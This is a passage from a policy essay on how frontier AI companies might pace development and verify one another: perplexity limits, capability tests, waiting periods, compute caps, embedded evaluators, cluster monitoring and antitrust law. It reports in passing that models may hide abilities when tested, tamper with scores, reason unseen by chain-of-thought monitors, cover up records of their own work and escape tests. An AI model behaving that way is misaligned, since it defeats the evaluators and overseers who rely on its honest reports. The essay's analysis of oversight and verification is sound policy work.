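Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. For these reasons, Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and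 several of his colleagues stressed that he had not made a specific proposal.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall, not the scores themselves.

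Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. If a model as capable as GPT-4 split the same text into 30 percent more tokens, its log perplexity per token would fall from 0.91 to 0.70, and it would appear to have reached Pachocki's window without any improvement.

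Companies can easily fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text instead of the number of tokens, and by all using the same text. An outside body would have to keep that text secret and replace it often, because a model that had trained on it would appear to predict better than it does.

Kaplan's other objections are harder to meet. His main one is that pretraining loss does not register what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests:

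| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's own models show the same gap, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan compares scores only within one index, so differences between indexes don't weaken his point. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group of that name, Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch's public one and added its own tests, so scores on the two are not comparable.

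Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI during that time, because most of its progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months and estimated how their scores on Epoch's index depended on perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Under a limit, progress would therefore continue at about half the pace, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the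 figure would hold for closed frontier models, especially if companies put all their effort into work the limit doesn't cover.

Half the pace might be a useful slowdown, but only if companies report their scores honestly. Kaplan objects that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it can otherwise be as capable as anyone likes. A company could make smaller changes of this kind that an auditor might not notice. Davidmanheim still considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

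Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic's experiments support this worry. A model that the company deliberately trained in faulty environments learned to break out of tests and tamper with its scores.

But progress in pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning. A limit on how low perplexity can go might therefore help people see what a model is doing, even if it is a poor limit on capability in general. The protection would be incomplete, because changes to a model's design can also increase unwritten reasoning. Nobody has measured whether the harm from a shift to reinforcement learning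 would outweigh this benefit.

### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up Pachocki's idea in their statement for OpenAI. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they wanted developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They did not ask anyone to stop, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

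Combined with Pachocki's essay, the proposal would work roughly like this:

1. The companies agree on a first threshold, measured by perplexity and other tests.
2. They write down what they must achieve before anyone may pass it. Pachocki puts monitorability first, and gives as an example a successor to the systems that now read a model's written reasoning.
3. They develop models up to the threshold and work on the missing safeguard.
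4. Once they have shown that the safeguard works, they set the next threshold and a new condition for passing it.

This design could solve a problem with fixed-length pauses, which end whether or not anyone has used the time well. It also gives each company a selfish reason to do safety research, because the research would let it proceed.

Perplexity does not fit the principle very well, however. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, but perplexity does not compare a model with people. Even small language models predict the next token better than people do, so no perplexity score marks the point where a model matches human ability in general.

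The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it binding. It gives no number for the first threshold, and Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast about capabilities rather than a threshold. As Constantin noted, it also names nobody to enforce the limits. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, read OpenAI's text as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, but it fairly describes the company's binding commitments so far.

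The lack of a timetable may matter most. If log perplexity keeps falling at the rate METR found for the period since February 2026, it will fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate, this would take almost three years. The companies might therefore have only months to agree on a first threshold before someone passes the most natural place to set it.

The companies might also reach the threshold and find no way past it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a strict condition would turn pacing into an indefinite pause. The companies would then face heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence, so it matters a great deal who judges whether they have met the condition.

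### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Testing models for dangerous abilities seems more direct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and the developer measures how much more often those with the model succeed. Some developers also specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards.

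A limit based on such tests would allow harmless progress. A model could become much better at translation or medicine without getting any closer to the limit. Unlike pretraining loss, the tests also reflect everything a model has learned by the time it is tested.

However, they can find only the dangers someone has thought to test for. This is a serious gap if Pachocki is right that the next capabilities may be ones nobody is testing for. Trials with people are also slow. If a new generation of models arrives every two months, a careful trial could easily take longer than that.

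Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-3 answered 43.9 percent of the questions correctly on a popular knowledge test called MMLU, and GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the scores. A limit based on such a test can no longer separate dangerous models from much more dangerous ones. The companies would have to replace the test, and each would prefer a new one on which its own models stay below the limit.

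A model may also deliberately do worse on a test. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often, and a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities. A company that wants to stay below a limit has little reason to look hard for hidden abilities. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not on track to play the role people expect of them, even though many safety commitments depend on them. These tests are still useful as an alarm because a bad result is good evidence of danger, but a reassuring result is much weaker evidence of safety.

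### AI's share of research work

A company could also agree to limit the share of its research that AI does. That share tracks recursive self-improvement more closely than any test score does. Kaplan wants companies to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, along with models' overall capability and their ability to evade monitoring.

However, the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast with AI's share at 26 percent, Anthropic's estimate for August. It could go up to 10 times as fast at 90 percent and 20 times at 95 percent. A five-point error in measuring the share would hardly matter at 26 percent, but at 90 percent it could mean missing a doubling of speed. A limit would therefore need the most accurate measurements when people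 can check the least of the work themselves.

Companies are far from measuring AI's share of the work that accurately. Anthropic had its own model rate the work, and another company could divide up the tasks differently or use a more generous judge. A company could also put a person nominally in charge of each task without changing who does it. A limit on AI's share would mostly produce arguments about definitions, but the share is still worth publishing because a sharp rise would be a warning whatever the exact figure.

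### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's proposed law includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to research better models. He compares this to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

Suppose each generation takes 60 days of work and needs the previous generation's help. With a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is now trying, a generation takes 74 days, so progress runs at 60/74, or about 81 percent, of its former pace. With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, a generation takes 135 days and the pace falls to about 44 percent. The ends of his range give 50 and 40 percent.

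The effect depends on how fast the generations would otherwise come:

| Work per generation | Pace left after a 14-day wait | Pace left after a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 62% |
| 60 days | 81% | 44% |
| 15 days | 52% | 17% |

A fixed wait between generations slows a company more as its research speeds up. Even if AI could do a whole generation's work in an afternoon, a 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year. Its main advantage over the other candidates is that it works without anyone knowing how capable the models are or where the danger begins.

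These percentages overstate the slowdown because they assume that all work stops during the wait. In practice, people and the older models keep working. If research goes 80 percent as fast with the older model as with the new one, a company completes 60 days' worth of work in 75 days, finishing the next generation just as the wait ends. Its pace therefore falls to 80 percent instead of 44 percent. With the 14-day wait, the pace falls only to about 96 percent.

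Waits can also overlap. A company that finishes a small improvement every week can start a new wait every week, and after the first 75 days it will gain a slightly better research assistant each week. It then always works with a model that is 75 days old. This holds the company back only slightly when progress is slow, but a lot when 75 days bring as much progress as a year once did.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the wait into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In both cases, the delay is only two or three times as long as a single wait, because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Like Lifland, they conclude that the wait would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The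 reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the forecast's many guesses about how AI will speed up research.

A waiting period for new models, measured in days, would be the same length for every company, but companies could disagree about when it starts. A model can go on learning for months, so the law would have to define when it counts as new. If the rule covered only a company's own research, the company could also sell a model during the wait, and a rival could use it for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes a wait that applies only inside the company from one that also covers outside users.

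### Limiting the computing power for research

Another proposal would limit the computing power that goes into research on more capable models, rather than the compute for any single training run. It resembles the common rule in Gan's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their computers and use no more than 15 percent of their computing power for capability research. In one of its examples, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent, raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, and gives more to safety work.

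This would make restraint cheaper, because the company can sell much of the computing power it takes away from research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of recursive self-improvement by about a year. That is almost three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, though the two estimates measure slightly different things. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up something more lasting.

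A percentage cap, unlike a wait, weakens as a company's computing power grows. If a company quadruples its computing power, 15 percent of the new total equals 60 percent of the old one. The companies would have to lower the percentage as their data centres grow, or set the cap in absolute terms. They would also have to agree on what counts as capability research, a problem Anthropic already faces with its own wait.

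Unlike a limit on finished models, the cap slows the search for better methods. Stein-Perlman objects that under limits on capability, companies would keep accumulating better ways to train models. These methods would be another form of the overhang, alongside chips, because companies could use them all at once when the limits ended. A rival that stole them could do the same.

elifland and romeo consider a cap on research computing about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. If politics allowed it, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run. The two also fail in different ways. Growing data centres would weaken the cap, while faster research would strengthen the wait. Perplexity and tests of dangerous capabilities could then help companies decide when to tighten either one, so an unreliable score would do less damage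 than if it were the limit itself.

Both rules depend on knowing what a company's computers are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that this is true even of a waiting period, which does not mention computing power. A company could run its newest model on unmonitored chips to do forbidden research.

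## How rivals could check one another

A cap on research computing or a wait between models works only if each company can tell whether its rivals are keeping to it. If two companies had to choose only once whether to keep their promises, each would gain by cheating whatever the other did. If they face the same choice every month, a company that cheats may lose its rival's cooperation later. How much that threat deters cheating depends on how quickly the rival finds out.

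### How soon cheating must come to light

As before, a company gets *T* = 5 in a month when it races alone, *R* = 3 when both hold back and *P* = 1 when both race. The weight it gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's is *d*. Each company holds back until it learns that the other has raced, and both race from then on.

A company that keeps its promise gets *R* every month. One that cheats gets *T* for the *k* months before its rival finds out, and *P* from then on. Keeping the promise pays at least as well if

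*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth 28.7 if the rival discovers it after six months and 30.9 if the rival takes seven, so the rival must discover cheating within about six months to deter it. At this weight, a payoff a year away counts for only 28 percent of one today. The weight falls if a company expects the contest to end soon, because the rival then has less time to retaliate.

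The formula assumes that a cheater who is caught falls back to 1, level with its rival. But months of secret research may leave the cheater with a better model and better methods, which it can keep. The table shows how many whole months the rival has if the cheater keeps part of its advantage.

| Weight on next month | Cheater gets 1 a month once caught | Cheater gets 2 | Cheater gets 3 or more |
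|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 7 | None |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | None |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | None |

In the last column, cheating is worthwhile even if the rival notices the next day, because a caught cheater does at least as well as an honest company. Recursive self-improvement could put the companies in this position, and exposure would then come too late. To prevent cheating, someone would have to learn of a forbidden training run before it started and be able to stop it, or a penalty from outside the game would have to cancel the gain.

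Checks have to be accurate as well as fast, because false alarms can also undermine an agreement. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a mistaken accusation ends it. Future cooperation is then worth less, and at a weight of 0.9, the time available to catch a violation falls from six months to four.

### What someone would have to see

| What to check | What it would reveal | Who could see it |
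|---|---|---|
| Training runs | When a company starts a new model, and how large it is | Data-centre operators see chips and power use; evaluators inside the company can see what is running |
| Unreleased models | How far ahead the company really is | Staff, and anyone the company lets in |
| AI's use in research | Whether the company respects a waiting period or a cap | Staff, and evaluators who can read the records of internal use |
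| Safety tests | Whether the safeguards that a threshold requires exist and work | Evaluators who can repeat the tests; the public sees a summary |

Products on the market are a poor guide to the second row. Anthropic's August risk report covered an unreleased "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8 and 50.3 percent. A rival that judged Anthropic by those two models would have underestimated the company.

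Anthropic's 14-day wait falls in the third row. To check it, someone would need records of which model did which research task on which day, and enough knowledge of the work to tell capability research from other work. Satellites can't provide either, so most proposals place a person on site.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research looks for deception in AI models, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo points out that the behaviour behind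 the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would check safety practices, report incidents, verify that a company keeps its commitments, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

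Rival AI companies have already accepted the same examiner. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting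 firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack.

This kind of access has already changed what outsiders know. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but a rival deciding whether to hold back would have wanted the private version.

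METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. In the game with a weight of 0.9, four months is soon enough if a caught cheater loses its advantage, but too late if the cheater keeps even a modest part of it.

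OpenAI promised the same kind of access on 12 September, when Sam Altman called Amodei's idea great and said his company would follow. Ten days later it published principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix a problem before anyone discloses it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security hole, but if the company has broken a promise, it gives the company longer to benefit from cheating.

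OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months finding out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse them during training. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and cheating.

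The terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

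OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the value of their work, but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

A more important restriction for checking an agreement between rivals is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Competitors have no other way to see those models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the full findings, but rivals won't. The four assignments cover alignment and safeguards, not how much computing power OpenAI devotes to more capable models, so even perfect reports from all four groups would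 not show whether the company had slowed down.

### Independence, and who pays

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they examine. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and desks. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment closely resembles contract work.

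Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

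Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute worried British officials, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), but they could not overrule it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. To do this, every frontier company could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators to companies. Rivals could also have a say in who is assigned. For example, OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who enter its offices, and if Anthropic had to approve them too, it would have more reason to trust their findings.

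### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest of them. Banks pay for this through compulsory fees but don't choose their examiners.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's consent | A six-week agreement |
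| Published findings | Mostly none, since the law keeps them confidential | Conclusions, with some evidence removed | A report on released models only, with some evidence removed |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No, but it can complain to a board committee |

Even with legal powers, bank supervisors have missed or tolerated serious trouble. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The Comptroller's review in 2017 found that its examiners knew by early 2010 of 700 internal complaints about sales practices but failed to follow them up properly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve admitted that its staff had seen many of the weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough.

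Working close to a bank can also soften an examiner's judgement. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to tone down a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. They dismissed her in 2012. The New York Fed denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But the public was able to hear, from recordings she had made secretly, how gently supervisors could treat the bank.

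In all three cases somebody inside had noticed a problem and the supervisors did too little about it, so more access would not have helped much. Gyges is therefore right that an evaluator without authority is no substitute for a bank regulator. But an agreement between rivals may require less of an evaluator than bank supervision does. If a caught cheater loses its advantage, the evaluator only has to tell the other companies the truth, and they can punish the cheater by going back to racing. METR can publish its conclusions, which a bank examiner generally can't. If the cheater would keep its lead, though, publication changes nothing, and the evaluator needs the power to stop a training run, which only a government can give it against the company's will.

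### Watching the computing clusters

Monitoring the data centres where companies train their models avoids most of these personal ties. Data centre operators know how many chips a customer is using and for how long. But some operators compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic while building its own frontier models. Companies would therefore trust these records only if a neutral body collected them.

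In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report training runs of more than 100 trillion trillion operations, along with any computing cluster capable of 100 million trillion operations a second. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal. A cluster just large enough to be reported could finish a reportable run in less than twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent. Quarterly reports of completed runs could arrive long after the model was in use, so companies would have to announce large runs in advance.

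Inspectors could catch violations without examining everything. If a company secretly spent 10 percent of its chip time on forbidden research, checking 44 randomly chosen hours on randomly chosen chips would give inspectors a 99 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the hidden share were 1 percent, they would need 459 checks for the same chance.

That calculation depends on inspectors having a complete list of the chips and recognising forbidden work. Both are hard. A company could rent chips abroad through another firm, and in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks from outside a lot like answering customers. Cluster monitoring is therefore good at catching a huge undeclared pretraining run, but much weaker at showing whether a company has kept a new model out of its research. It works best together with evaluators, who can check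 whether the work's declared purpose is the real one.

### Reports of accidents

Incident reports give rivals another way to see what happens inside a company. Rivals can also use the reports to check their own systems for the same faults, which is useful even without an agreement to slow down.

Incident reporting is a weak check on speed. A company can break a waiting period without having an accident, and one that searches hard for incidents will look worse than one that doesn't search. Reports can also come late, as when OpenAI explained its September halt more than a month after the halt began. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests, so a rival may learn nothing from them.

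Aviation has a reporting system that reduces the penalty for admitting mistakes. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing the reports. AI companies would probably report more near misses to a similar body than to a regulator that could fine them for each one.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Employees can see everything in the table of things to check, and they are present when a company decides to break a promise. Whether they tell anyone depends on what they think will happen to them if they do.

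In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked with outside organizations or on the company's safety standards. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

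They face serious accusations of mishandling confidential information, including leaking to the news site The Information, dealing with outsiders beyond the limits of their jobs, reading an executive's email and sharing a memo meant for the board. OpenAI holds secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal, so if it believed these accusations, it had an ordinary reason to act. A company that ignored such breaches would do a poor job of protecting its model weights.

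The three gave OpenAI's oversight bodies a different account in a letter, which Dent (2026) reported on 9 October in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied the leak and pointed out that the resulting article, about model designs that are harder to monitor, had undermined their own work. They wrote that Korbak had followed the company's existing rules while OpenAI was still drawing up rules for an unprecedented investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had coordinated with board members and senior executives and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

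Wang had received access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the memo with them.

Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but the dismissals affect other employees either way. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the dismissals as evidence that companies should not police themselves.

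The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI kept METR but did restrict outside auditors. Under Apollo's agreement, its evaluators can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and, to some extent, protect employees, since Apollo won't publish a remark made in passing. But Apollo can make little use of a worried employee's claim without documents to support it.

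Legal protection for whistleblowers usually covers reports to public authorities or to managers inside the company. It may not cover an engineer who tells an outside evaluator such as METR that their company has broken an agreement with its rivals to slow down. The agreement could close this gap if each company allowed any employee to report to the evaluators and promised in writing not to punish anyone for doing so.

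### Secrets

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of the evidence. Anthropic said it had removed material from METR's assessment to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing exactly how a company doubled the speed of its research would help competitors do the same, which would speed up the race that the disclosure was meant to slow.

If the evidence stays secret, everyone has to trust the judgement of whoever evaluates it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing verification and audits before the science can support them. Companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so two honest experts could read the same files and disagree. Cotra therefore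 wants the evidence to be public, so that more people can argue about it and standards can develop.

How much a company has to reveal depends on what it has promised. An evaluator can say, without describing any research, whether a company kept a promise not to use a model for capability research before 15 March, but others can check a claim that the model is safe enough only if they see the evidence. This gives waiting periods and computing caps an advantage over thresholds that a company may pass once it has shown adequate safeguards. METR's right to disclose that a company has removed important evidence helps in both cases, because readers at least learn where they are relying on trust.

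An evaluator that works inside several companies also becomes a tempting target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. Because METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, a single break-in could expose both companies' secrets.

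Even with good security, honest evaluators who see only what a company shows them can't prove that it has no other model, no other cluster and no research under another name. They also can't rule out that a model is hiding its abilities from its own developer. In October, METR warned that AI systems may start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems. Since AI agents now do much of the research, an agent that altered the records of its own work could put a company in breach of an agreement without anyone there knowing.

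## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists four features that would make a joint slowdown work: commitment, notice to the other companies, verification and consequences for defection. Rivals need these before they can trust each other. But the same features would help a plaintiff prove in an American court that the slowdown broke the law, because they would be evidence that competitors had made a deal and of what its terms were.

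### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

Competitors make an agreement when they knowingly commit to a common plan. The agreement doesn't have to be written, signed or secret, and a court can infer it from what they said and did. Companies that merely behave alike have not made an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably both holding back some reinforcement learning in August 2026. If each decided this for itself, neither violated Section 1, but the same pauses could have been a conspiracy if one company had offered to stop on condition that the other stop too.

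Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies must then show that it also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have helped competition as much.

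A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists direct restraints on prices, output and competitive bidding, and deals to divide up a market. A coordinated pause is formally an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as a limit on output. Felstead considers this a key barrier to a joint pause.

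A court might still choose the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), even though the case concerned a limit on the number of televised college football games, because teams must agree on some things, such as the rules of play, to have any football to sell. The Court then weighed the limit and struck it down. AI companies would find it hard to use this reasoning, because each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

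Even under the rule of reason, a court looks at effects on competition, so avoiding the harm that a race does to outsiders would probably not count in the companies' favour.

### Which steps carry the most risk

| Step | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Very low | It has agreed with nobody |
| Companies share safety findings | Low | They learn about hazards, not about each other's plans |
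| Companies adopt common tests | Low, if each decides alone what to do with the results | Industries often set joint standards |
| Companies delay releases together | High | Customers wait for products they would otherwise have |
| Companies agree on a limit to capability | High | They stop competing on what customers pay for |

Sharing safety findings, such as a report on how an AI agent escaped from a test, resembles sharing information about cyber threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, jointly stated that this law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. The antitrust risk rises if companies also exchange prices, launch dates or training schedules.

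Verification is awkward because it involves details that rivals want to know, such as when a company will start its next training run. An independent evaluator can reduce the problem by collecting these details and telling the other companies only whether the company kept its promise.

Congress has also given joint research some protection through a 1984 law that it later widened. Courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance owe actual instead of triple damages if they lose. Frontier companies could use this law for shared work on alignment. But it excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, so it would not protect a cap on capability research.

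Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The top half of the table supports him, but legal problems begin when companies promise each other to hold something back.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such a promise in detail in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

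1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for a remedy.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

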